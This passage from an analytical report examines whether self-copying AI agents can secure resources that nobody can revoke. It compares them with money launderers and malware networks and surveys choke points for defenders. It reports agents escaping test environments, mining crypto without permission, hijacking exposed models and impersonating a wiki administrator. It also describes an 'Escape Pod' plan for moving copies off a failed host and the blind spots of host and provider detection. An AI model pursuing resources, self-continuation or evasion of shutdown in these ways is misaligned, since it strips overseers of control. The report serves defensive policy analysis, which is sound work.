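Accounts also conflict on whether anyone could switch these agents off. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, cite Spore.fun as an example of agents that no human can stop. Hu and Rong reported that the developers had a kill switch that could end any agent at will. Botao Amber Hu co-wrote both papers. A sealed chip can prevent outsiders from reading an agent's keys or altering its code while still running a program with a built-in off switch. Phala's team designed the experiment and supplied its hosting.

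The founder's wallet is better evidence that self-custody works. An agent without a bank account had held its own money and paid for hosting for almost five months. But nobody is known to have tried to take that money, so the experiment did not test how well the wallet would resist a determined opponent.

### Automaton

In February 2026 a developer known as Sigil announced what he called the first AI to earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human, as EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports. The software's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, describes an agent that on its first run creates an Ethereum wallet and receives a starting instruction from its human creator, then looks for paid work. As its balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. It stops running when the balance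 reaches zero.

A successful automaton can rent a new virtual machine, put money in a new wallet and write a starting instruction for its child. The child also inherits three fixed laws, and the first forbids harming people or breaking into systems, even to survive. An automaton can edit most of its own code but not these laws. But the code is public, so a person could change the laws before launching an automaton.

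These agents hold their own private keys, but the documentation's term for them, "sovereign", is misleading in nearly every other respect. Automatons run on Conway Cloud, which also sells them access to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi models. Conway's release notes describe its own model service as a fallback for an agent with no OpenAI key. According to the crypto exchange OKX, Conway's closed-source servers also handle the accounting and check payments. The agents pay in stablecoins, which the issuer can freeze.

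A parent and child with separate wallets could therefore both stop on the day Conway closed their virtual machines. In the selection argument's terms, an automaton is close to type R. Someone could adapt the public code to rent from several other hosts, but the resulting lineage would have changed type through human choice rather than selection.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied "Bro, this is wrong" to Sigil on 19 February, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He objected that such projects lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AI. The crypto site CryptoRank reports that he also rejected the claim to sovereignty because Automaton ran on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic. The documentation supports him on this, and Automaton depends even more directly on Conway.

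An agent can also lose access to a model for reasons that have nothing to do with that agent. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply with a US government order. Blockchain Commons, which promotes computing that users control, took this as proof that a government can switch off a leading model overnight. Anthropic's other models kept working, so an automaton with a choice of models could have kept running, but one built around either disabled model would have had to change.

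Nobody appears to have published a count of how many automatons cover their costs. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, posted by Tiphis, is written in the voice of an agent called Fortune Cat, which had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours (about ten days). An agent could last that long on the money it started with. Even a longer run would not show that an agent was earning enough from customers to cover its costs, because Automaton includes a command that lets the agent's creator add money.

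### Counting agents on a public registry

Each automaton registers an identity under ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agents, but the registry is not a reliable count of agents with wallets. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration on three networks up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 identities. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file and listed at least one service, which comes to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. Listing a service does not show that anyone has paid for it, so the number earning money may be far smaller.

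Ownership is also concentrated. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents. On Base, one account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses. Counting each registration as an independent agent would greatly overestimate how many lineages hold this kind of identity.

A permanent reputation in the registry can also be unreliable. Almost anyone can review an agent without having dealt with it, at a median cost of about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, as probably belonging to coordinated groups of fake accounts.

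The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. The registry sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, so a single rating of about −155,000, submitted in one cheap transaction, would bring that average down to zero. An agent could lose the benefit of a record it had kept for years this way. The standard's designers expect customers to filter out untrustworthy reviewers, which would defeat this attack, but the services meant to judge reviewers do not exist yet.

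### OpenClaw agents looking for paid work

A Japanese team tested more directly whether agents can earn a living. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents built on OpenClaw for about twelve weeks, with a starting balance of $600. The agents had no assigned task except, in effect, to keep running. They could write, build websites, use social media and look for customers. The researchers created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and could halt any agent.

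None of the six earned enough to keep running. On 9 May the researchers dropped the original plan and began paying an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance, for a book of essays by an agent called sami. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an agent earned outside any task they had assigned.

The agents failed even when they were active. OpenClaw's standard instructions tell an agent not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April the researchers removed that clause and told the agents that they were artificial life. Unprompted activity then rose steeply, though other changes may have contributed. Income did not rise with it. Even the agent nyx, which used a local model that no provider could withdraw, needed the allowance. Making an agent's resources harder to revoke does little for it if hardly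 anyone will pay it.

Platforms did revoke some of the agents' access. According to samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on the agent sami's blog, the publishing site dev.to banned sami's account and the Japanese site Zenn suspended another, both without giving a reason. A third site limited its posting. One marketplace for agents rejected every bid, and another produced no jobs. An earlier post, samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, also reports that the code-hosting site GitHub suspended the agent and acknowledges that other people fund it.

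The agent's figures may be unreliable. Its total of $2,370 is exactly 79 days at $30, which suggests that the agent calculated it from the daily budget, but the earlier post gives the same total for 75 days. The $30 budget also differs from the $15 in the researchers' paper. The $50 came from one early contract, which the researchers presumably do not count as income the agent found for itself.

These bans make it harder to tell whether revocation or lack of income is selecting among agents. When a platform closes an agent's account, the agent loses customers and stops later, when its money runs out. Anyone who recorded only the final event would blame lack of income. In the formula for s, such a ban would lower the agent's growth before revocation and leave its measured revocation rate unchanged.

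This changes the threshold at which type U gains share, which was a type R revocation rate of 0.20 in the earlier invented example. If marketplace bans cut type R's growth before revocation from 0.30 to 0.20 a week and did not affect type U's growth, the threshold would fall to 0.10. Bans on accounts that bring in customers could therefore help type U even if few agents lost their servers. But type U agents would need customers of their own, and the OpenLife agents found almost none anywhere.

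Other attempts to earn money have had mixed results. In *Cycle 195*, Koylan published a similar account from an agent called ClawdBot, which looked for rewards for fixing open-source software. Projects had accepted three of its 38 code submissions, and it had earned nothing. The agent described a zero balance as death, but it was still running after 194 work cycles without income, so somebody else must have been paying. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That money came through platforms that could have closed the account, and the profit depends on how much the posts cost to produce.

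The models behind these agents are improving quickly. Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An agent using that model might have earned much more than sami did, if a platform had let it keep an account and its fees had covered the cost of the model.

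Even without shutdowns, the OpenLife agents planned for losing a host. They designed a procedure called Escape Pod, in which the group must agree that an agent's host is dead before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere. Masumori and colleagues describe no wave of bans that could have selected for this, so it is modest evidence that agents can prepare for revocation in advance, though their instructions encouraged them to think about their own survival.

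Stories about surviving agents also spread more widely than stories about failures. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* retells the experiment based on a thread on X. In this version, the researchers walked away, five agents ran out of money, and sami supported itself through freelance work and book sales. The researchers' paper describes close human help and an allowance that kept all six running. Cases collected from social media would include many such survivors and few agents whose owners quietly stopped paying.

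### Who could have stopped them

All of these agents had someone who could have stopped them or cut off much of their income.

| Agents | Launched by | What they held | Who could stop or hinder them | What ended the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Andy Ayrey | Crypto wallet and X account | X, by suspending the account | No known line of copies |
| Spore.fun | Marvin Tong and Phala Network | Wallets with sealed keys, their own memecoins, X accounts | The developers, through a kill switch; X | Mostly failure to attract buyers, under the developers' rules |
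| Automaton | Conway Research | Ethereum wallets, stablecoins, ERC-8004 identities | Conway; model developers; the stablecoin issuer | A zero balance, by design; no published count |
| OpenLife | Masumori and colleagues | A budget, websites and platform accounts | The researchers; model providers; platforms | No copies; without the allowance, all would have run out of money |

Of these parties, only the publishing and coding platforms that closed sami's accounts are known to have used their power against the agents. Conway wants more automatons, and Phala's team wanted its experiment to continue. The low number of known shutdowns is therefore very weak evidence of how hard a shutdown would be. A company trying to remove these agents would usually have needed to contact one host or developer.

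There are also too few family trees of agents to compare. The only documented one is from Spore.fun, and its 14 agents all held the same kinds of resources.

### Agents that took what they used

Humans deployed and funded the agents in the table. Agents that escape a test start without a budget, and in the known cases they have mostly used whatever they could reach. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major incidents by September 2026. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. Some of their edits appeared under an administrator's username with one Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

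The wiki was free for the agents to use and required no identity check, and its real administrator could take it back. It gave them a place to exchange messages but no computing power, so they still depended on OpenAI to run their models. OpenAI apparently knew about the incident for months before the public did, so outsiders had no reason to look for similar messages on their own sites.

The experimental agent from scientists linked to Alibaba, which left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, came closer to supporting itself. Mining earns coins by doing calculations for a blockchain network. A miner does not need customers, a good reputation or an account on a freelance site, which the OpenLife agents could not get or keep. But mining is usually profitable only if somebody else pays for the hardware and electricity. Once the owner notices and stops it, the income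 ends, though any coins already sent to a wallet remain. Nothing suggests that this agent used its coins to rent a computer or start a copy of itself.

The malicious agent reported in October 2026 also used other people's property, by hijacking language models that were exposed to outsiders. An agent that can do this doesn't need to buy model access, so it could keep working without a wallet. As with other seized resources, defenders would have to cut off its access one owner at a time.

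## What criminals and malware operators did when their resources were seized

Since about 2021, money launderers have mostly moved from crypto coins that nobody can freeze to coins that a company can. We would expect the opposite if revocation pushed survivors toward resources that nobody can take away, because banks, police forces and software companies have been closing criminals' accounts and seizing their servers for decades. The shift also complicates Marino and Juels's expectation that AI agents will copy human criminals. They write that the difficulty of stopping crypto payments has made crypto a favorite of money launderers, and presume that it will appeal to agents for similar reasons.

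### From bitcoin to stablecoins

Bitcoin's share of illicit crypto transactions by value fell from roughly 70% in 2020 to about 7% in 2025, while stablecoins' share rose from 15% to 84%, according to figures reported by the news site BeInCrypto. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) describes bitcoin as criminals' clear first choice through 2021 and puts the stablecoin share at 63%.

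All these numbers come from Chainalysis, a company that sells crypto-tracing software. Official bodies mostly rely on the same data. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, repeats the 84% figure in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) and puts the total illicit volume for 2025 at $154 billion.

The last jump, from 63% to 84%, is weak evidence about ordinary criminals. PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions* puts the usual stablecoin share at roughly 60% and attributes the rise in 2025 to A7A5, a stablecoin linked to Russia. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, A7A5 must have carried about $92 billion, more than half of the illicit volume Chainalysis found that year. Such a coin is a poor example of a revocable resource, because its issuer may well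 be able to freeze it but is unlikely to do so at Washington's request.

Excluding A7A5 leaves about $37 billion in stablecoins, against about $11 billion in bitcoin, so criminals still moved toward freezable coins, though less than the headline figure suggests. Part of that move reflects wider use of stablecoins, since criminals who want to be paid tend to use whatever other people hold. Stablecoins made up 30% of all transaction volume on blockchains in 2025, according to FATF, but their 60% share of criminal transactions was still twice that.

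The figures have two weaknesses that matter more for the selection argument. Chainalysis can count only activity it identifies as criminal, so it may miss offenders who moved to coins designed to hide their transactions. Volume also measures what people move rather than what they hold. A gang that kept its savings in bitcoin for a year and changed them into a stablecoin only to pay a supplier could appear in the data mainly as a stablecoin user.

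Offenders did not go back to banks, either. FATF reports that most illicit stablecoin activity takes place between people who trade the coins with one another and do not deal with the issuer. Many of them hold their own keys, so only the issuer can freeze their coins. These offenders have moved only part of the way toward resources that cannot be revoked. It is hard to say how many have done so, because only 31 of the 133 jurisdictions that answered a question on the subject in FATF's survey (2026) collect data on transfers between private wallets.

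### How much the issuers have taken

Offenders have kept using stablecoins while issuers froze more and more of them. Reuters' *Tether says it has frozen $4.2 billion of its stablecoin* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Tether had frozen about $4.2 billion of its USDT over links to crime, most of it in the previous three years. Over the same three years, USDT in circulation grew from around $70 billion to more than $180 billion. The total frozen reached $4.4 billion in April, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). A single theft in October added about $1.57 billion to the frozen total, bringing it to at least roughly $6 billion.

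The owners of frozen coins rarely get them back. The law firm EMM Legal's guide *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* counts 4,858 addresses that Tether blacklisted over twelve months, which held more than $2.24 billion. Tether has removed only 3.6% of the addresses it has ever blacklisted, and in 2025 it destroyed more than half of the USDT it had frozen.

The $2.24 billion frozen is just under 2% of the $129 billion of illicit stablecoin volume in 2025, and about 6% of the $37 billion that remains without A7A5. These are rough estimates of the risk, because the periods don't match exactly and freezes by Circle and smaller issuers are left out. The volume may also count the same dollar each time it moves between criminal wallets, so the chance of losing it at some point could be higher than these percentages. Still, criminals appear to risk losing only a small share of their funds.

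### Why offenders accept the risk

FATF gives several reasons for this preference, most of which would apply to any business. Stablecoins keep their value between a sale and the next purchase, are easy to exchange, work on several blockchains and cross borders quickly. FATF notes that for North Korean agencies that buy and sell military equipment and raw materials, the alternative is often carrying cash across a border.

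Criminals' choice of asset also depends on what other people will accept. Those who want national currency often go to unlicensed brokers, and FATF reports that these brokers typically demand stablecoins. A launderer who kept funds in ether would have to find a different broker or convert the money first.

In the selection argument's formula, these are the costs of unrevocability, and most offenders act as if the costs outweigh the protection. If they are judging the risk correctly, using only native coins must cost them more than the few percent they lose to freezes. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the cost of unrevocability, but it is rough. Some offenders surely underestimate the risk, and others may have no choice because their victims or customers pay in USDT.

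Native coins could be less inconvenient for an AI agent than for a criminal. A drug trafficker eventually wants money to spend in shops, while an agent mainly needs computing power, which some sellers will supply directly for ether. FATF has found cases of offenders buying goods with crypto and never converting it into national currency, but says data on how common this is remain limited. However, an agent with $3,000 is a far less attractive target for a freeze than a trafficker with $3 million, so it has less to gain from native coins. Unless issuers began looking for rogue AI specifically, most agents would probably keep their working money in stablecoins, as most criminals do.

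### Offenders who did look for something safer

Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, responded to a freeze much as the selection argument predicts. The group laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, according to FATF. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin, USDH, which it marketed as impossible to freeze. FATF sees the freeze as a direct cause of the launch, and the US Treasury's FinCEN wrote that Huione "intentionally launched" the coin to avoid freezing controls, as DL News' *US cuts off Huione over $4bn crypto laundering* reports.

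The frozen sum was less than 1% of what Huione had laundered, so even a small loss can prompt a large organization to protect itself against the next one. This was switching rather than selection, because the company's managers decided to change and less cautious launderers did not first have to go out of business.

Huione also kept using coins that others could freeze after it launched USDH. Global Ledger, another analytics vendor, found that wallets it attributes to Huione were still active in May and June 2025 and repeatedly sent out 2 million USDT at a time. Huione could use USDH only with people who would accept it, and many of its partners apparently still wanted Tether's coin.

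USDH was revocable in the sense used here, because its holders depended on Huione to honor it. The US government could therefore target Huione instead of the coin. FinCEN's *Huione Group Final Rule* (2025) barred American banks from keeping accounts that would give the group access to the US financial system. Huione tried to get around this too, and FinCEN later proposed extending the ban to H-Pay Service and any other successor.

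Iran may provide a second case. Addresses linked to its Revolutionary Guard received several billion dollars in crypto in 2024 and 2025, and Tether froze its coin at some of them in mid-2025. FATF warns that the freezes may in future encourage sanctioned Iranian groups to use coins such as DAI, a stablecoin that is backed by other crypto assets and has no freeze function. Stablecoins backed by crypto assets made up only 3% of stablecoin activity in 2025, so any large group that switched to them would be moving to a much smaller market.

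### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 North Korean hackers stole about $6.36 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. The theft is a useful comparison because the same hackers held freezable and unfreezable coins at the same time.

Tether froze its first batch of the stolen coins 37 minutes after the main theft and Circle followed three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which draws on the analytics vendor TRM Labs. Together they froze about $1.8 billion in those 40 minutes. Within hours the two companies had frozen about $2.4 billion, according to Daodu's *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (2026). By 12 November the total across several companies and networks was $2.7 billion. Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) adds that US prosecutors had court permission to seize or restrain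 $1.2 billion of it.

TRM Labs estimated two days after the theft that the hackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, or 38% of everything they had taken. Excluding the frozen $2.7 billion, those coins make up about two-thirds of what was left. The freezes alone would have produced most of that increase, because they removed a different kind of asset and left the ether and bitcoin.

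The FBI saw that the hackers also converted stolen assets, mainly into ether, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Some of the $2.4 billion may therefore have been other assets when it was stolen, and nobody has published the figures needed to separate the two effects.

The hackers' ether could still be frozen on Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency powers to freeze 8,425 of the stolen ether, worth about $19 million. This was about 2% of the total, as the hackers held some 420,000 more elsewhere.

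North Korean launderers usually return to stablecoins in the end, even though issuers can freeze them and much of the industry is looking for the thieves. After stealing nearly $1.46 billion in February 2025, they spread the money over more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets. FATF describes their usual last step as converting the laundered funds into a stablecoin, often USDT, and selling it to a broker for national currency. They use coins that nobody can freeze while the pursuit is most intense, then switch to a freezable coin to cash out. Someone surveying their wallets would classify the same group as type U in the first week and type R some months later.

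### Sanctions on a mixer

Tornado Cash is the opposite case, in which the resource was almost impossible to remove and the authorities tried to drive people away from it. It is a mixer, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools many users' coins so that outsiders can't easily tell whose are whose. Nobody could change or delete its main contracts. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Americans could no longer legally use it, and its website went offline.

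In *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used Ethereum's public records to compare activity before and after the announcement. Transaction volume and the variety of users fell immediately and stayed lower, but the contracts kept working and people never stopped using them. The economists also found that many of the operators who assemble Ethereum's transactions into blocks left out Tornado Cash transactions. The rest included them, so users could still get payments through.

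This kind of comparison can't fully separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the slump in crypto prices that began a few months earlier, but a general slump would not explain a sudden fall on the day of an announcement. The most likely explanation is that ordinary users had the most to lose. Someone who wanted privacy for a lawful payment now risked prosecution, or having an exchange refuse the coins afterward, while a North Korean hacker already faced both risks.

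If so, the sanctions changed who used the mixer, and those who stayed were probably more criminal on average than those who left. This seems to fit the selection argument's prediction that the share of resistant types rises while the total falls. The remaining users also had fewer other people's coins to hide their own among, so the mixer protected each of them less. An agent that relied on a service like this could lose much of that protection even if nobody shut the service down.

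A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no power to sanction contracts that nobody owns or controls, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The New York Fed study came out before that, so it can't show whether lawful users returned.

### Emotet comes back

Malware operators lose servers and hijacked computers rather than savings. Emotet, one of the most damaging malware networks of its time, infected computers through email attachments and sold access to other criminals. In 2021 police and other agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, a case *Personality Self-Replicators* uses to support its comparison of self-copying agents to computer viruses. The police then used the seized servers to send infected computers an update that removed the malware. Few takedowns have been so thorough, yet Emotet was spreading again within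 a year.

Emotet returned when another criminal network, TrickBot, installed it on computers TrickBot had already infected. Its operators again controlled it through ordinary servers, which police or hosting companies could seize as they had before. They had therefore survived a very harsh round of revocation without moving to anything harder to revoke. They replaced what they had lost with the same kinds of resources, because new servers were cheap and they still had the software, the skills and TrickBot's help.

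Replacing lost resources quickly is a third possibility besides selection and switching, one the selection argument tends to omit. A lineage that can do this may have little reason to protect its resources. In the formula, fast regrowth is a high value of g_R, which can outweigh a high revocation rate for a long time. So when a lineage survives a takedown, defenders can't take its survival as evidence that it held anything unrevocable.

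### Instructions on the Bitcoin blockchain

Glupteba, a network of about a million hijacked Windows computers, used a resource that nobody could take away. The computers normally got their orders from the operators' servers. If those servers disappeared, the computers could look for the address of a new one in transactions on the Bitcoin blockchain.

In December 2021 Google and several hosting companies took down Glupteba's servers. Google also closed accounts the network used and sued two of its alleged operators. The blockchain messages remained, and the operators could add new ones. By the middle of 2022 Glupteba was running a new campaign, which the security firm Nozomi Networks traced partly through those public messages. Even so, Google reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78%.

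The backup worked as designed, yet the network shrank by more than three-quarters. The blockchain messages only gave infected computers the address of a server, and the operators still rented each new server from a company that could switch it off. The messages were also public, so anyone who knew where to look could learn a new server's address as soon as the infected computers did. The operators also needed advertising accounts, payment services and customers, all of which companies could refuse them.

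Glupteba also had the blockchain backup before Google acted; security researchers had described it in 2019. The backup's presence after the takedown therefore doesn't mean that the takedown selected for it. The same is true of crypto wallets that rogue agents' designers choose in advance.

### How far the comparison goes

These cases support a weaker claim than the one about AI lineages. Offenders who lose a resource look for protection, especially when they are large or expect to be hunted, but most still rely on things that others can take away because those are more useful. The cases provide little evidence about selection in the strict sense, because shares of illicit volume combine the effects of offenders quitting, offenders switching and newcomers choosing stablecoins from the start. A proper test would follow the same groups for years, some with frozen assets and some without, and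 only the Huione case comes close to that.

Software agents also differ from criminals in that police cannot arrest them. An arrest takes away skills and contacts that freezing an account would leave intact. Deleting every copy of an agent would be as final, but defenders would have to find them all, and whoever launched the first one could launch another.

Offenders who stay free keep what they know even after losing everything else, as Emotet's operators did. An agent's notes about suppliers and past mistakes are in its own files and disappear with its last copy, but its general skill comes from the model, so any new agent on the same model starts with it. Models also learn from published text, which includes many accounts of freezes and takedowns. A new lineage could therefore start with lessons that human criminals took years to learn, even if it doesn't descend from any agent that was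 banned.

Agents would probably react faster too. Emotet took most of a year to return, and launderers took several years to move from bitcoin to stablecoins. An agent could convert its money into ether within minutes of reading that an issuer had frozen another agent's wallet. Tether's first freeze after the Binance theft took 37 minutes, which was fast enough to catch nearly a billion dollars from human thieves, but software already watching for a freeze might have moved the money first.

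A large population of persona replicators might depend on one company's model to think, a weakness that criminal gangs don't share. The nearest human equivalent is dependence on Tether, whose coin is held by thousands of unrelated offenders. That dependence has cost them billions of dollars but hasn't driven most of them out, because Tether freezes particular addresses after someone has linked them to a crime. A model provider would also first have to identify which customers were rogue agents.

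## Choke points for defenders and the side effects of using them

Most companies that could cut off a rogue agent can easily refuse a customer but would struggle to work out which customer is the agent. The table lists the main choke points, which are parties that many agents must go through and that can refuse them.

| Choke point | What it can see | What it can do | Which agents it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
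| Hosting companies | Payment details, network traffic, how hard a server is working | Close the server and the account | Persona replicators, and weight replicators on rented servers |
| Model providers | The text of requests and replies | Cancel the API key | Persona replicators that use a hosted model |
| Stablecoin issuers and exchanges | Payments on the public ledger; exchanges also hold identity documents | Freeze coins or refuse to exchange them | Either kind, once its bills come due, if it or its suppliers need those coins |
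| Decentralized compute providers | Activity on their own machines, often little about the customer | Stop the copy on one machine | Either kind, one copy at a time |
| Device makers and internet providers | Software versions; the volume and destination of traffic | Repair flaws, quarantine a connection | Replicators on seized devices |
| Marketplaces and websites | An agent's work, messages and account history | Suspend the account | Agents that need customers |

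### Hosting companies

*Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies plan how to spot servers that call model providers often and watch them for signs of danger. Many ordinary web applications make the same calls, so false alarms would be a serious problem. In an example with invented figures, a host has a million such servers, 100 of them run by rogue agents, and its detector catches 99% of the rogue agents but wrongly flags 1% of the other servers. It would flag 99 rogue agents and about 10,000 legitimate customers. Closing every flagged server would cut off roughly a hundred customers for each agent stopped, so the host would have to investigate flagged servers before closing them, which takes staff and time.

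Identity checks at sign-up would give the host more information about its customers. An executive order of January 2021 directed the US Commerce Department to propose such checks for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, so the United States appears to have no general know-your-customer rule for cloud computing.

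The proposal had many critics. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, predicted harm to its industry, users' privacy and national security itself. ITIF, a technology think tank, supports the aim in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argues that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, describes a risk of online age checks that would apply here too. Companies that collect passports and selfies create a store of data that hackers want, and even systems that pass on only a cryptographic proof of age need a real identity check earlier.

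An identity check would also miss an agent that uses its owner's credentials, which is one of the more likely cases. The agent in the harmless example in *Personality Self-Replicators* rented a server this way. A host that checked the account would correctly identify the owner and approve it. The check might still help later, because the host would know whom to contact if the agent misbehaved.

The rules now in force are narrower and target China rather than rogue AI. Since January 2026, companies in China that buy certain advanced American chips have had to run "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the Federal Register. US policy on data centers elsewhere has changed repeatedly. In May 2025 the government announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan for advanced chips. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*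 concluded that, without the rule, no US export control would restrict renting out cloud computing. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department dropped another worldwide plan in March.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed part of the gap when it took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Data centers have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

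The rule would hardly affect a rogue lineage. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. DeepSeek-R1 can run on 16, about 2% of that. A lineage also has no headquarters that a data center could look up. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

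Nvidia may soon know more than regulators do about who rents its chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the company asks smaller cloud providers who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia has not published these requirements. A customer list would help investigators trace a large and unusual buyer, but it would not reveal an agent using somebody else's account.

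### Model providers

A model provider can see more than a host because the agent's reasoning passes through the provider's computers. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that providers work out in advance how to detect requests from self-copying agents and how to block them if necessary.

Persona replicators are easier to detect in one respect. A hosted model usually starts each request with no memory of the agent, so the agent has to resend its instructions every time. Copies of one persona therefore send nearly the same text from different accounts, and a provider that had identified one copy could search for the rest. Copies that had rewritten their files would be harder to match.

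Blocking everything that looks like an OpenClaw agent would be simpler, but it would cut off many users, nearly all of them presumably harmless. OpenClaw was already the most popular project on GitHub in March 2026. Searching requests for a persona's text also intrudes on customers' privacy, because they send providers contracts, medical notes and unpublished code. Providers act mainly under their own terms of service, which let them move quickly but may leave little recourse for a customer whose account is closed by mistake.

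### Stablecoin issuers and exchanges

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* says the best opportunities for financial control are at the points where crypto is exchanged for national currency, goods or other crypto, and at wallets whose keys a company holds. Marino and Juels add that some exchanges and issuers enforce identity rules poorly or operate from countries with few rules, so control at these points is uneven.

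In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered to. It takes effect no later than January 2027. Tether and Circle already freeze coins, so the law matters more for new issuers that might otherwise have offered a coin without that function.

*Personality Self-Replicators* proposes that financial companies decide in advance when signs of an agent should trigger stricter identity checks. The essay presents shutting down tokens as less promising, since agents may be able to issue new ones faster than anyone can deal with the old ones. But a new token is worth something only if people buy it, and most of the Spore.fun agents could not find enough buyers even with help from their developers.

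After a freeze, an agent that has paid for a month of hosting can still run for the rest of that month and try to earn more money. A small business that sold computing power to a rogue agent in good faith might also have its own coins frozen by mistake, and Tether has unfrozen very few of the addresses it has blacklisted.

### Small providers, household devices and internet connections

On a decentralized compute network, the marketplace is a better place to refuse service to a lineage than any single machine, if the marketplace's software lets anyone do so. A person renting out a single gaming computer lacks the means to investigate who owns a foreign company. But identity checks would remove one of the main attractions of these networks for lawful customers who want privacy or have no bank card.

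The November 2026 rule may apply to some of these networks. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. It is unclear whether the hundreds of independent providers joined by a marketplace would count as linked data centers.

Device makers can repair the flaws that let an agent in. Britain has required makers of connected consumer products to stop using universal default passwords since April 2024, which closes one of the easiest ways in. Such rules work less well for the cheap off-brand television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's experiments, because their sellers have little reputation to lose and may never issue an update.

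*Personality Self-Replicators* also mentions keyword filtering by internet providers and content distribution networks (companies such as Cloudflare that deliver web pages for other sites). An internet provider can usually see where traffic goes and how much there is, but encryption hides the words. A content distribution network often handles the decrypted page, so it could search for a known persona's text. Keyword filters would also catch researchers and journalists who quote that text. Quarantining a connection works better against a seized device, but it can cut off a family's internet access because of a television box they did not know was infected.

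### Marketplaces and websites

Freelance platforms can suspend an agent's account, as several publishing and coding sites did with sami's. Until recently, websites had trouble singling out one account when many people's agents reached them through one shared service. Cloudflare complains that a website can see the agent but not the person behind it, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). A new identifier, the Hashed User ID, lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking everyone else who uses it.

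Some cloud agents sign their traffic, while others work inside a customer's ordinary browser session and may look exactly like the customer (Loosemore, 2026). In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore recommends that businesses check signatures where they exist and also limit what any visitor can do, with spending caps, a new request for confirmation before any serious action, and a way to undo mistakes. These limits would still apply to a rogue agent without a signature, but they would also require human customers to confirm more of their own purchases.

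### Can anyone stop an agent from paying for compute?

In mid-2024, AI safety researchers argued online about whether cutting off computing power was a practical way to contain rogue agents. One side thought defenders would struggle to stop agents from making money through crime but could fairly easily stop them from spending it on compute. This side argued that a lineage of agents would become more visible the more work it did, and that if governments could agree to slow AI development sharply, they could presumably agree to restrict rogue agents too.

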